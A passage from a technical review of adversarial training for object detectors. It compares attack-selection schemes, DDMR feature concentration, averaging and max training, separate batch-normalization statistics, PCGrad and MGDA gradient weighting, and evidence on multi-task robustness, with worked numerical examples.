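On KITTI, training on objectness attacks alone works best by a wide margin. Under the objectness attack, it beats three-way selection by 7.17 points and MTD by 13.30. On COCO_traffic, all the adversarially trained detectors are within about three points of each other, and objectness-only training leads localization-only training by only 0.07 points. Three-way selection comes first, but it leads combined-loss training by less than 0.2 points under both attacks, which is a small gain for the extra computation, since combined-loss training needs only one attack per image.

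The choice of test attacks favours objectness training. The combined-loss attack does almost the same damage as the objectness attack on the undefended detector, so the two columns for each dataset are nearly the same test. A detector trained on objectness attacks should do well on both.

It is therefore surprising that the other schemes help so much. Training on localization attacks, which hardly hurt YOLOv4 themselves, raises its score under the objectness attack by 9.43 points on KITTI and 11.06 on COCO_traffic. Training on classification attacks raises it by 10.86 and 9.54 points, respectively. The largest gain from any scheme on COCO_traffic is 12.60 points, so adversarial training against any of the losses achieves most of that gain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on an attack protects only the part of the detector it targets.

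Choi and Tian don't report the trained detectors' accuracy on clean images, so readers can't tell whether objectness training reduces it more or less than the alternatives do.

### Does leaving out a task explain MTD's low score?

MTD is the weakest of the adversarial schemes on KITTI, but probably not mainly because it neglects one task at a time, as the objection holds. Training on only localization attacks or only classification attacks neglects the other kind at every step, yet these schemes beat MTD by 1.73 and 3.16 points, respectively, under the objectness attack. MTD can switch between the attacks from one image to the next, so it should have beaten both schemes if neglect were the main problem.

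A different training recipe may explain the gaps. Choi and Tian don't say whether they added clean images when training the single-loss detectors. If they did, and MTD trained only on adversarial images, as in the original algorithm, then MTD was at a disadvantage unrelated to its selection rule. The gaps could also be due to chance, since they are small and each score comes from a single trained detector.

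They attribute the difference between the datasets to greater misalignment between the classification and localization gradients on KITTI. Improving one kind of robustness would then be more likely to harm the other, so training only on objectness attacks would work better. On COCO_traffic, the gradients would be less misaligned, so it would be safe to include all three attacks. This explanation accounts for the order of the schemes on both datasets, but they introduce it after seeing the scores and don't measure the misalignment on either dataset.

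Dataset size is a simpler possible explanation. With batches of 8 and 50 passes through the data, the KITTI detectors received about 23,000 weight updates and the COCO_traffic detectors about 447,000. If detectors learn faster under some training schemes than others, their scores could differ widely after the shorter run but only slightly after the longer one. KITTI's mAP is also the mean of only three classes, so a six-point change in the cyclist score alone moves it by two points.

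The seven-point difference on KITTI between objectness-only training and three-way selection suggests that three-way selection often kept a classification or localization attack instead of the objectness attack. If the objectness attack usually gave the highest total loss, the two schemes would train on nearly the same adversarial images and should end up with similar scores. Three-way selection could easily favor the other attacks, because an attack can raise the total loss a lot through a term that has little effect on detections. Counting how often the algorithm kept each attack would show whether it did, and might show that total loss is a bad selection criterion for YOLOv4.

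None of these scores can show a trade-off between classification and localization robustness, because Choi and Tian don't test the trained detectors against classification or localization attacks. They chose the two test attacks because they are much more destructive. With a budget of 4, the classification attack lowers the undefended YOLOv4's mAP on KITTI by only 2.64 points and the localization attack by only 4.11, so training could recover little. A trade-off may exist, but it would barely affect this detector's mAP.

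Objectness training can also defend against latency attacks, a practical use that doesn't depend on the conflict. These attacks slow a detector down, typically by flooding it with false boxes that non-maximum suppression must sort through. *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines training on objectness attacks with extra attention to the background. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for devices such as robots, this defence restored processing speed from 13 frames per second to 43.

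### Concentrating the useful features

In later work, the same group tried to change the features that the two tasks share. *Improving Deep Detector Robustness via Detection-Related Discriminant Maximization and Reorganization* (Choi, Lan and Tian, 2025) attributes a detector's vulnerability to features that are irrelevant to detection but still influence its output. Its method, DDMR, concentrates the useful information in a few feature dimensions and deactivates the rest.

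A linear example shows why this might help. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of features, and an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.1. The attacker can change the score by up to 0.2 through two useful features with weights of 1, and by another 0.5 through 100 irrelevant features with weights of 0.05. Setting the irrelevant features' weights to zero removes the 0.5 and barely affects correct detections, but the attacker can still change the score by 0.2 through the useful features.

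The same researchers give formulas for a related training loss in *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (Lan, Choi and Tian, 2025), a paper on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. They start from the feature maps just before the detection heads. For each object, they take the part of the map inside the true box and record the highest value in each channel. They label the resulting list of numbers with the object's class.

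They then look for directions in this feature space that separate the classes. Let $S_w$ measure how much the lists vary among objects of the same class, and $S_b$ how much they vary between classes. A direction $v$ that separates the classes well has a large $\lambda$ in

$$S_b v = \lambda S_w v.$$

For a single channel, $\lambda$ is the variance between classes divided by the variance within them. A channel with a between-class variance of 9 and a within-class variance of 1 has $\lambda = 9$, and one that responds equally to cars and pedestrians has $\lambda = 0$. With three classes, as on KITTI, at most two directions can have a nonzero $\lambda$.

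For one feature map, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} - \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k + \beta\,\|S_t - \text{diag}(S_t)\|_1,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$ is the ordinary detection loss, the $\lambda_k$ are the $K$ largest values and $S_t = S_b + S_w$. The second term rewards class separation. The last term penalises correlations between channels, so that each useful direction tends to settle in a channel of its own. Modern detectors have several feature maps at different scales, and Lan and colleagues add up the two extra terms over all of them. The extra terms lengthened training by about 10 percent and raised clean mAP by 0.3 to 1.6 points, depending on the detector and dataset. That paper tests compression and clean accuracy, not robustness.

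This loss favours classification over localization. It uses the box coordinates to determine where to collect features, but training maximises the separation between classes. Taking the highest value inside the box also discards its position. A channel that marks the left edge of every object, whatever its class, would have a $\lambda$ near zero, and only the ordinary detection loss would protect it. The clean scores suggest that this does not greatly harm localization. If DDMR defines its discriminants in the same way, it would mainly make class features more robust.

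Choi and colleagues report that DDMR also reduces the misalignment between the two tasks and their gradients. This is plausible, because two heads that rely on the same few features have fewer ways to differ. In the extreme case of a single active feature, both input gradients are multiples of the same pixel pattern. Their cosine is then +1 or −1, because increasing the shared feature may raise both losses, lower both, or raise one and lower the other. Concentrating the features can therefore make the gradients more similar or more opposed, depending on the heads.

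Better gradient alignment lets one perturbation raise both losses further, so it isn't a defence by itself. Choi and colleagues present this effect as an advantage, arguing that aligned gradients produce stronger attacks and that training on stronger attacks produces a more robust detector. Zhang and Wang instead left the gradients as they were and avoided mixing them.

Choi and colleagues tested four detectors on KITTI and COCO with white-box attacks and with black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see the network's weights. On KITTI, they report that robustness rose by up to 12.4 percent without adversarial training and by up to 28.0 percent with it. The gain without adversarial training is more direct evidence for their account of why detectors are vulnerable, since the detector wasn't trained on attacks. Such gains can be misleading if a method only makes gradients less useful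 to an attacker, which is a good reason to include black-box attacks. The 28.0 percent gain is harder to credit to DDMR alone. If the comparison is with an undefended detector, the gain includes the effect of adversarial training, and training on the 2022 objectness attacks had already raised YOLOv4's score on KITTI by 21.0 points without any change to its features.

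## Combining attacks or updates instead of choosing one

Max-loss selection computes two attacks on every image and discards one. A developer could instead merge the two losses into a single attack, train on both altered images, or keep the attacks unchanged and adjust how training combines their weight gradients. Most of these ideas come from image classification and multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. Researchers have tried only some of them on detectors.

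### One attack on a weighted sum

The cheapest way to use both losses is to give each a weight and maximize

$$w_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + w_l\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}.$$

With a single FGSM step, this takes twice as much compute as ordinary training. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the gradients of the classification and localization losses at pixel $i$. FGSM moves the pixel in the direction of $\text{sign}(w_c a_i + w_l b_i)$. As with an unweighted sum, the larger term sets the direction where the signs differ, so the pixel follows the classification gradient when $w_c|a_i| > w_l|b_i|$. The pixel moves by the full step even when the two terms almost cancel.

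The usual combined-loss attack weights the classification and localization losses as the training loss does. SSD weights them equally, while *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* puts a separate weight on the localization term. These weights balance the two tasks in training but don't necessarily balance them in an attack.

Suppose the classification gradients in the earlier four-pixel example were ten times larger, (30, −10, 20, 5), and the localization gradients stayed at (−1, 2, 1, −1). Their sum is (29, −8, 21, 4), which has the same signs as the classification gradients, so the combined-loss attack raises the classification loss by 65 and lowers the localization loss by 3.

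Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, here 65 and 5, removes the difference in scale. The normalized gradients add up to about (0.26, 0.25, 0.51, −0.12), so the attack changes the pixels by (+1, +1, +1, −1) and raises the losses by 35 and 3. For linear losses, the largest possible rises are also 65 and 5, so the attack achieves 54 percent of the maximum for the first loss and 60 percent for the second. But it raises the total loss by only 38, compared with 62 without normalization. Since training minimizes the total loss, normalization makes the attack more balanced but the training example weaker.

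Normalizing the gradients can also give too much influence to a loss that barely matters. If the boxes already fit well, the localization gradient might be a thousand times smaller, at (−0.001, 0.002, 0.001, −0.001). Normalizing would still produce the same attack, which gives up 30 points of classification loss to gain 0.006 in localization loss. Over several steps this may be less wasteful than it looks, because the gradient of smooth L1 grows as the boxes move away from their targets. Normalizing also needs a separate backward pass for each loss, so it takes 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training.

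CWAT, the class-weighted scheme of Chen, Kung and Chen, is another choice of weights. In the notation of Li and colleagues, its attack maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i\, l_{\text{cls},i} + \sum_i w_i\, l_{\text{reg},i},$$

where $i$ runs over the objects in the image and $w_i$ depends on how many objects of the same class it contains. Each object has one weight for both of its losses. CWAT therefore changes which objects dominate the attack, but it doesn't directly change whether classification or localization does.

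Chen and colleagues' experiment with capped losses is the best evidence that balance matters in a detector. Capping the losses brought combined-loss training much closer to MTD. None of the detector studies discussed so far reports training on normalized gradients.

### Training on both examples

Instead of merging the losses, a developer can keep both altered images, $x_C$ and $x_L$, and minimize the average of their total losses:

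$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathcal{L}(x_C) + \mathcal{L}(x_L)\big].$$

If both attacks take one FGSM step from the same random start, averaging needs three forward and four backward passes, or 3.5 times the compute of ordinary training. MTD needs the same compute, because averaging skips MTD's comparison but updates on two images instead of one. Tossing a coin to choose each image's attack, and computing only that attack, takes twice the compute of ordinary training. It gives the same weight gradient as averaging does on average, but with more noise. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes this random choice as an existing method for image classifiers.

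Averaging has been studied for longer in image classification, where the attacks differ in the kind of change they can make. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every pixel by a small amount. An $\ell_1$ attack has a limit on the sum of all changes, so it can change a few pixels a lot, and an $\ell_2$ attack has a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared training on the strongest of several such attacks ("max") with training on all of them ("avg"). They also included small rotations and translations of the image.

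*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) added a method that chooses among attack types at every step. Both studies used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly when the attacker can pick the worst attack type for each image.

| Study and dataset | Attack types | Max | Average | Choice at every step |
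|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, MNIST | $\ell_\infty$, rotation and translation | 83.8 | 82.9 | not tested |
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, rotation and translation | 65.7 | 65.2 | not tested |
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ | 61.1 | 59.4 | not tested |
| Maini and colleagues, MNIST | $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ | 42.1 | 34.9 | 58.4 |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ | 34.9 | 40.6 | 47.0 |

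The max and average strategies are nearly tied in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments. They tested on 1,000 images, so an accuracy near 60 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The gaps are larger in Maini and colleagues' experiments, but max does better on one dataset and average on the other.

On CIFAR-10, max training did worst against $\ell_1$ attacks, with 39.4 percent compared with 54.0 for averaging. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found a related problem in classifiers. Strengthening one training attack tended to make its loss the highest, so max training became much the same as training on that attack alone. Averaging still includes every attack, but a strong one can dominate the average.

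Another option is to adjust the weights of the attack types during training so that the hardest type counts most. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) reports that this slightly outperformed plain averaging over $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, though neither method was always best when the two attacks differed greatly in strength.

### One budget and two losses

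These results apply only partly to detectors, because the usual attacks on a detector use different losses over the same set of allowed images, whereas the attacks on the classifiers share one loss and differ in which images they allow.

Max selection is justified when there are several sets of images and each attack searches one of them. The worst image overall is also the worst in any set that contains it, so if each attack finds the worst image in its own set, the strongest attack finds the worst image overall. This reasoning fails with two losses, because the image with the highest total loss may not maximize either one.

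Tramèr and Boneh's argument also depends on the attacks having different perturbation sets. They construct a task with one strong feature and many weak ones. Small $\ell_\infty$ changes can overturn all the weak features together but can't flip the strong one, whereas an $\ell_1$ attack can flip the strong feature by concentrating its whole budget there. They prove that no classifier for this task can average less than 50 percent error over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The proof doesn't apply to a detector's classification and localization attacks, because they share one perturbation set.

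The experiments also differ in how well training on one attack protects against another. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network trained only on rotations and translations had an accuracy of 0.0 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Zhang and Wang's SSD trained only on classification attacks scored 32.2 mAP under the localization attack, slightly more than MTD did. Detectors therefore start with much less of the problem that averaging and max selection are meant to solve.

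Tramèr and Boneh also tested attacks that mix two types, such as a smaller rotation followed by a smaller pixel change. Against networks trained with max selection, mixing $\ell_\infty$ changes with rotations and translations reduced accuracy from 65.7 to 56.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8 to 62.6 percent on MNIST. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ with $\ell_1$ changes reduced it only from 61.1 to 58.0 percent. Training on separate attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to an attacker who combines them, and this applies to detectors too.

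But blending two finished images is a poor way to combine attacks on a detector. In the original four-pixel example, averaging the classification and localization attacks changes the pixels by (0, 0, +1, 0) and raises the total loss by 3. The combined-loss attack raises it by 6.5 because it sets the change at each pixel separately and uses the full budget at all four.

Averaging is easy to apply to object detectors. Its training examples are weaker than MTD's when measured by total loss, since the average of two losses can't exceed the larger one. Averaging might work at least as well as MTD if MTD's advantage over combined-loss training comes from easier examples, but it should do worse if the advantage comes from finding stronger ones.

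### Choosing a direction at every step

Maini and colleagues' method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single perturbation over many steps. At each step it tries one move for every attack type, returns each result to that type's allowed set, and keeps the one with the highest loss as the starting point for the next step. Max selection runs each attack to the end before comparing them, so no attack starts from another's result.

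MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, max training exceeded 40 percent accuracy in only 10 percent of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while MSD exceeded 50 percent in about 40 percent of them. They got reasonable results from the simpler methods only after enlarging the $\ell_1$ budget for averaging and restarting the $\ell_1$ attack more often for max training.

The corresponding method for a detector would take one small step on the classification loss and one on the localization loss, keep the image with the higher total loss, and repeat. Each step would take about twice as much computation as a step of PGD on the combined loss, because it needs two gradients and two comparisons.

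This would add little if the losses were linear. In the original four-pixel example, suppose each step changes every pixel by 0.5 and the budget is 1. The first classification step raises the total loss by 1.75 and the first localization step raises it by 1.25, so the method keeps the classification step. Linear losses have the same gradients everywhere, so the method makes the same choice again and ends with a total rise of 3.5, the same as max selection. For a small enough step under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, no step raises the total loss more than one that follows the signs of the summed gradient. Choosing between the separate losses can therefore help only when the losses curve enough that a step with a smaller immediate rise leads to a higher total loss later.

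In Maini and colleagues' setting, no single direction has this advantage, because each attack type has its own steepest direction and its own budget. Their large gains over max and average training are therefore weak evidence that a detector would see similar gains.

The detection literature contains something close to a choice at every step. Li and colleagues write MTD's attack as maximizing

$$\sum_i \max\{l_{\text{cls},i},\; l_{\text{reg},i}\}.$$

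PGD on this sum uses the gradient of whichever loss, classification or localization, is currently larger for each object. Zhang and Wang's published algorithm chooses between the two losses only once per image. Li and colleagues' formula can attack the class of one object and the box of another in the same image, but it compares losses in different units, as does the prose version in Baidu USA's patent document.

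### Separate normalization statistics

Training on both attacks may fail because attacked images have different feature statistics from clean ones. Batch normalization subtracts a channel's mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked images, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, so normalization turns a typical clean value of 0 into about −0.7.

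AdvProp, a training method for image classifiers, avoids this by keeping separate means and variances for clean and adversarial images while sharing all the other weights. After training, the developer keeps only the statistics for clean images, so the deployed network is no larger or slower.

Det-AdvProp adapts this to detectors. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* also tests a version, 3BN, with separate batch-normalization statistics for clean images, classification attacks and localization attacks. 3BN trains on all three versions of each image, which makes it the closest published test of averaging in a detector. If each attack uses its own statistics, 3BN needs five forward and five backward passes per training step, compared with one of each in ordinary training.

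Each cell of the table gives the mAP on clean COCO images, the mAP on corrupted ones, and the second as a percentage of the first. All attacks used a budget of 1.

| Adversarial images in training | EfficientDet-D3 | EfficientDet-D4 | EfficientDet-D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 / 28.8 / 61.5 | 49.3 / 30.1 / 61.1 | 51.3 / 31.4 / 61.2 |
| Combined-loss attacks | 47.1 / 30.4 / 64.5 | 49.6 / 32.7 / 65.9 | 51.6 / 33.4 / 64.7 |
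| Both attacks, separate statistics (3BN) | 46.7 / 30.6 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 32.5 / 66.1 | 51.3 / 33.5 / 65.3 |
| Selected by total loss (Det-AdvProp) | 47.6 / 30.8 / 64.7 | 49.8 / 32.8 / 65.9 | 51.8 / 33.7 / 65.1 |

3BN gains nothing on clean images. On corrupted images, Det-AdvProp scores slightly higher than 3BN with all three detectors. The paper credits 3BN with the highest robustness to corruption, which is true only when the corrupted score is measured as a percentage of the clean score. On EfficientDet-D3, 3BN leads by 0.8 percentage points on this measure entirely because its clean score is lower. With Det-AdvProp's clean score of 47.6, 3BN's corrupted score of 30.6 would give only 64.3 percent.

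The paper suggests that the two extra sets of statistics regularize the detector too strongly, so it underfits the clean images. Results from the smaller EfficientDets (D0, D1 and D2) fit this idea, since even Det-AdvProp lowered their clean scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points when its attacks maximized the training loss. For those models, the developers used a milder attack that pushes the detector towards randomly chosen wrong labels.

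However, 3BN adds a set of statistics and also trains on two adversarial images for every clean one, so clean images supply only a third of the loss terms. Halving the weight of each adversarial loss, or giving both attacks the same auxiliary statistics, would show which change causes the harm, but the paper reports neither test.

Det-AdvProp's gains are on clean images, corrupted images and images from another dataset, not on adversarial attacks. It adds 0.3 to 0.8 points on clean COCO images across the six EfficientDets, and 0.8 to 2.7 points on corrupted images, with the largest improvements for random noise. On Pascal VOC photographs, which the detectors had not trained on, it adds 0.2 to 0.8 points. Extra computation explains only a small part of the gains. Ordinary training for three times as long raised EfficientDet-D3's clean score by 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 for Det-AdvProp,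 and didn't improve its scores on corrupted images.

The paper also compares Det-AdvProp with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training at the same budget of 1. Adversarial training lowered D3's clean score to 45.3 but raised its corrupted score to 29.9. Det-AdvProp scored 47.6 on clean images and 30.8 on corrupted ones. Both methods select the stronger of two attacks, so the difference probably comes from Det-AdvProp's use of clean images in the batch and separate statistics.

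Separate statistics are a doubtful defence against an attacker. Det-AdvProp computes its training attacks through the auxiliary statistics, but the deployed detector uses the clean statistics, so an attacker would compute gradients through those. The shared weights may still provide some protection, but measuring it would require testing the detector under attack. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) uses several sets of batch normalization in video models trained on several attack types, and notes that AdvProp wasn't designed for robustness to multiple attacks.

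### Projecting the weight gradients

All the methods so far change the images or their statistics. A developer can also keep the images and change how the weight gradients add up. PCGrad, which *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* introduced, alters two gradients only if their inner product is negative. It then removes from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1.$$

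The update uses $g_1' + g_2'$. Suppose the backbone has two weights, the classification gradient is $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and the localization gradient is $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is −4. The projected gradients are

$$g_1' = (4,0) + 2\,(-1,1) = (2,2), \qquad g_2' = (-1,1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(4,0) = (0,1),$$

and their sum is (2, 3). The plain sum would be (3, 1). A small step against the plain sum lowers the classification loss in proportion to 12 but raises the localization loss in proportion to 2. A step against the PCGrad sum lowers both, in proportion to 8 and 1.

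PCGrad lowers the total loss less here, by 9 instead of 10, although its update is slightly longer. This is unavoidable for small steps, because the plain sum is the direction in which the total loss falls fastest. PCGrad can do better only when the step is long enough for curvature to matter. The paper proves that one PCGrad step leads to a total loss at least as low as a plain-sum step does if the gradients conflict strongly enough given their difference in length, the curvature is high and the step size is large. For gradients of equal length, the first condition requires them to be exact opposites.

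PCGrad can also get stuck when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 0), both projections are zero and training stops, even though a step based on their plain sum, (3, 0), would still lower the total loss. The PCGrad paper argues that this is unlikely in practice, since gradients computed on random batches are rarely exactly opposite.

In a detector, PCGrad could address conflict between the tasks or between the attacks. For the tasks, it would project the classification and localization gradients on one attacked image against each other. For the attacks, it would project the total-loss gradient on the classification-attacked image against the one on the localization-attacked image. With one-step attacks, the first version takes about 2.5 times as much compute as ordinary training if it uses a combined-loss attack, and the second takes about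 3.5 times as much.

### Pareto weighting

A set of weights is Pareto optimal if no other set lowers one loss without raising another. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for such weights by finding the shortest vector between the two gradients:

$$\min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \big\|\alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_2\big\|^2.$$

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. For two tasks, the best $\alpha$ is

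$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2},$$

clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If the shortest vector is zero, no small step lowers both losses. Otherwise a small enough step against it does.

With the gradients from the PCGrad example, $\alpha = 6/26 \approx 0.23$, and the update is about (0.15, 0.77). The three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Update direction | Fall in classification loss | Fall in localization loss |
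|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | 12 | −2 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 8 | 1 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.62 | 0.62 |

MGDA lowers both losses equally but makes much less progress than the plain sum, partly because its update vector is shorter. If the MGDA update were scaled to the length of the plain sum, it would lower each loss in proportion to about 2.5, which is still a far smaller total reduction.

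MGDA also tends to give more weight to the task with the shorter gradient. The gradients (4, 0) and (1, 1), for example, don't conflict, and their plain sum lowers both losses. But the formula gives $\alpha = -0.2$, which is clipped to 0, so the longer gradient gets no weight. In a robust detector whose boxes fit well, MGDA might therefore give most of the weight to a localization loss that is already small.

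The exact method needs a separate backward pass through the shared layers for each task. Sener and Koltun avoid the extra pass by choosing $\alpha$ from the derivatives with respect to the shared features, $u_{\text{cls}}$ and $u_{\text{loc}}$. They prove that this still leads to a Pareto optimal solution under assumptions they consider realistic. The resulting $\alpha$ can differ from the exact one, because gradients that align with respect to the features can still conflict with respect to the weights.

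MGDA can also weight input gradients when building an attack. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) found that, in attacks meant to fool several classifiers at once, the classifiers' input gradients were positively correlated but could differ hugely in magnitude, and that MGDA-style weighting handled this badly. In an attack on a detector, a plain sum lets the larger gradient determine how most pixels change, while MGDA would often have the opposite problem and let the smaller one do so.

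### Fixed weights as the baseline

PCGrad and MGDA are less different from a weighted sum than their geometry suggests. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad amounts to rescaling the losses at every step. In the example,

$$(2, 3) = 1.25\,(4, 0) + 3\,(-1, 1),$$

so PCGrad makes the same update as a sum with weights of 1.25 for classification and 3 for localization. MGDA's weights are 0.23 and 0.77, a ratio of about 1 to 3.3 compared with PCGrad's 1 to 2.4. Both methods choose the weights anew at each step, and the practical question is whether this beats choosing good weights once.

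Specialized multi-task optimization methods often do no better than fixed task weights. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that well-chosen fixed weights matched these methods on both training data and new data across a range of language and vision tasks. The paper also warns that earlier comparisons had not tuned their baselines enough. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) trained models with fixed weights taken from the specialized methods. The results were competitive but less stable, and the specialized methods' changing weights had settled to constant values later in training.

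The methods can still be useful despite these findings, because finding good fixed weights takes repeated training runs. However, they give the developer less control over the outcome. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that MGDA and PCGrad could in principle end at any Pareto optimal solution, because they aren't designed to minimize the original objective, the average of the losses. For a detector, one such solution might have robust classification but poor box predictions, and another the reverse.

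No published study appears to have applied gradient projection or Pareto weighting to an adversarially trained detector. The closest work, *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024), extends PCGrad so that the developer can prioritize one task when gradients conflict. It reports improvements over PCGrad in multi-task experiments, some with models that predict both bounding boxes and a segmented map from driving data, but it does not test adversarial attacks.

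Fixed weights are also unusually easy to tune for a detector. With two losses, only their ratio matters once the learning rate is adjusted to match, whereas a full search over weights for forty tasks would be infeasible. A developer could train at five ratios and test every detector against the classification, localization and combined-loss attacks. PCGrad or MGDA would then have to outperform the best of those five detectors to count as an improvement.

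## What other multi-task models show about robustness

Other networks besides detectors also share one backbone across several tasks. A network for indoor scenes might label every pixel (semantic segmentation), estimate how far away each pixel is (depth) and predict which way each surface faces (surface normals). Researchers disagree about whether sharing a backbone across tasks makes a network harder to attack. If it does, and misaligned gradients are the reason, then the misalignment that Zhang and Wang treat as a problem could also protect a detector.

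### How disagreeing gradients limit an attack

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a network becomes harder to attack as the number of tasks grows. Their attacker tries to raise the average loss of $M$ tasks. If $r_i$ is the input gradient of task $i$, the gradient of the average loss is

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i.$$

For a small perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$, the attacker can raise the average loss by about $\epsilon\|R\|$. Suppose every gradient has the same typical length $\sigma$ and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. Expanding the square then gives

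$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}.$$

If the gradients are identical, $\rho = 1$ and the attack is as effective as it is against a single task. If they are unrelated, the result is $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, so an attack on four tasks raises the average loss half as much as an attack on one. With two tasks, the single-task effect is multiplied by $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which is about 0.71 for unrelated gradients and 0.57 for $\rho = -0.35$.

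Misaligned gradients therefore protect a network against a combined-loss attack, but they also weaken the adversarial examples used in combined-loss training by the same factor. By aligning the gradients, DDMR would reduce this protection somewhat and strengthen the training examples.

The result assumes that the losses are linear over the whole perturbation, which is doubtful at a budget of 8, and that the gradients have similar lengths. If two perpendicular gradients have lengths 1 and 10, their average has a length of about 5, so adding the second task makes the average loss much easier to raise. Mao and colleagues also assume that the input gradients average to zero because the model has converged. Convergence implies this only for the weight gradients, but the argument still works if average inner products replace the covariances.

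The formula also assumes a limit on the perturbation's overall length. Most detection studies instead limit the change to each pixel, and unrelated gradients may then give no protection, as in the earlier example with gradients of (3, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2). If both gradients are spread randomly over all the pixels, they often have opposite signs at the same pixel, and the factor is again 0.71.

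### Tests with added tasks

Mao and colleagues tested the idea with per-pixel budgets on street scenes from Cityscapes and indoor scenes from Taskonomy. On Cityscapes, they attacked all of a network's tasks at once with PGD. A network trained only on segmentation had a mean IoU of 15.75 percent under attack. Adding depth raised this to 16.01, and then adding image reconstruction raised it to 16.36. Depth improved more, as its error fell from 6.81 for a depth-only network to 5.81 for the network with all three tasks.

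Another experiment on Taskonomy attacked one task at a time in 110 networks, each with a main task and an auxiliary task. With a budget of 4 and 50 PGD steps, the main task was more robust than in a single-task network in 90 of the 110 cases. The average improvement across all 110 was 10.2 percent. The formula doesn't predict this, because an attacker who targets only the main task doesn't have to balance damage to one task against damage to the other. If the gain is real, the auxiliary task must have changed the features that the main task uses.

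However, for each pair they tried two weights on the auxiliary loss, 0.1 and 0.01, and kept the more robust network. Even if the auxiliary task had no effect and the scores varied only by chance, the better of two networks would beat a single baseline two times in three, or in about 73 of 110 cases. The ten pairs with the same main task also share one baseline, so a baseline that scored low by chance could produce ten apparent improvements.

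Their adversarial training experiment is closer to the detector problem. For each batch, the multi-task network trains on images attacked through the main loss and then on images attacked through the joint loss. With depth as the auxiliary task, the segmentation score rose from 41.95 to 43.27 on clean images and from 17.05 to 19.45 under Houdini, an attack aimed directly at that score. Training on both kinds of attack didn't prevent improvement, but the auxiliary loss had a weight of only 0.01, so it could hardly have conflicted much with the main one. The published algorithm also updates the multi-task network twice per batch and the single-task network once, so the extra training may explain some of the gain.

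### Task weights and stronger attacks

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested the claim on Taskonomy with 935 task combinations. Adding tasks helped when the attack's overall length was limited, as in the theorem, but didn't help reliably under per-pixel limits, particularly above 4. When they attacked one task in networks with the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 backbones, 80 percent of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts.

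The type of budget can't fully explain the disagreement, because Mao and colleagues also used per-pixel budgets. The task weights may matter more. Ghamizi and colleagues weighted all tasks equally in their main comparison, while Mao and colleagues gave the auxiliary task a small weight, chosen for robustness.

Ghamizi and colleagues then tried weights that earlier researchers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. The table shows how much attacks with a budget of 8 increased the attacked task's error relative to its clean error. A value of 5.61 means the error rose by 561 percent. Auto-PGD is a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs.

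| Attacked task | Added task | PGD, equal weights | PGD, tuned weights | Auto-PGD, equal weights | Auto-PGD, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | none | 0.82 | n/a | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Segmentation | depth | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Depth | none | 5.61 | n/a | 23.88 | 23.19 |
| Depth | segmentation | 5.74 | 1.25 | 17.17 | 18.27 |
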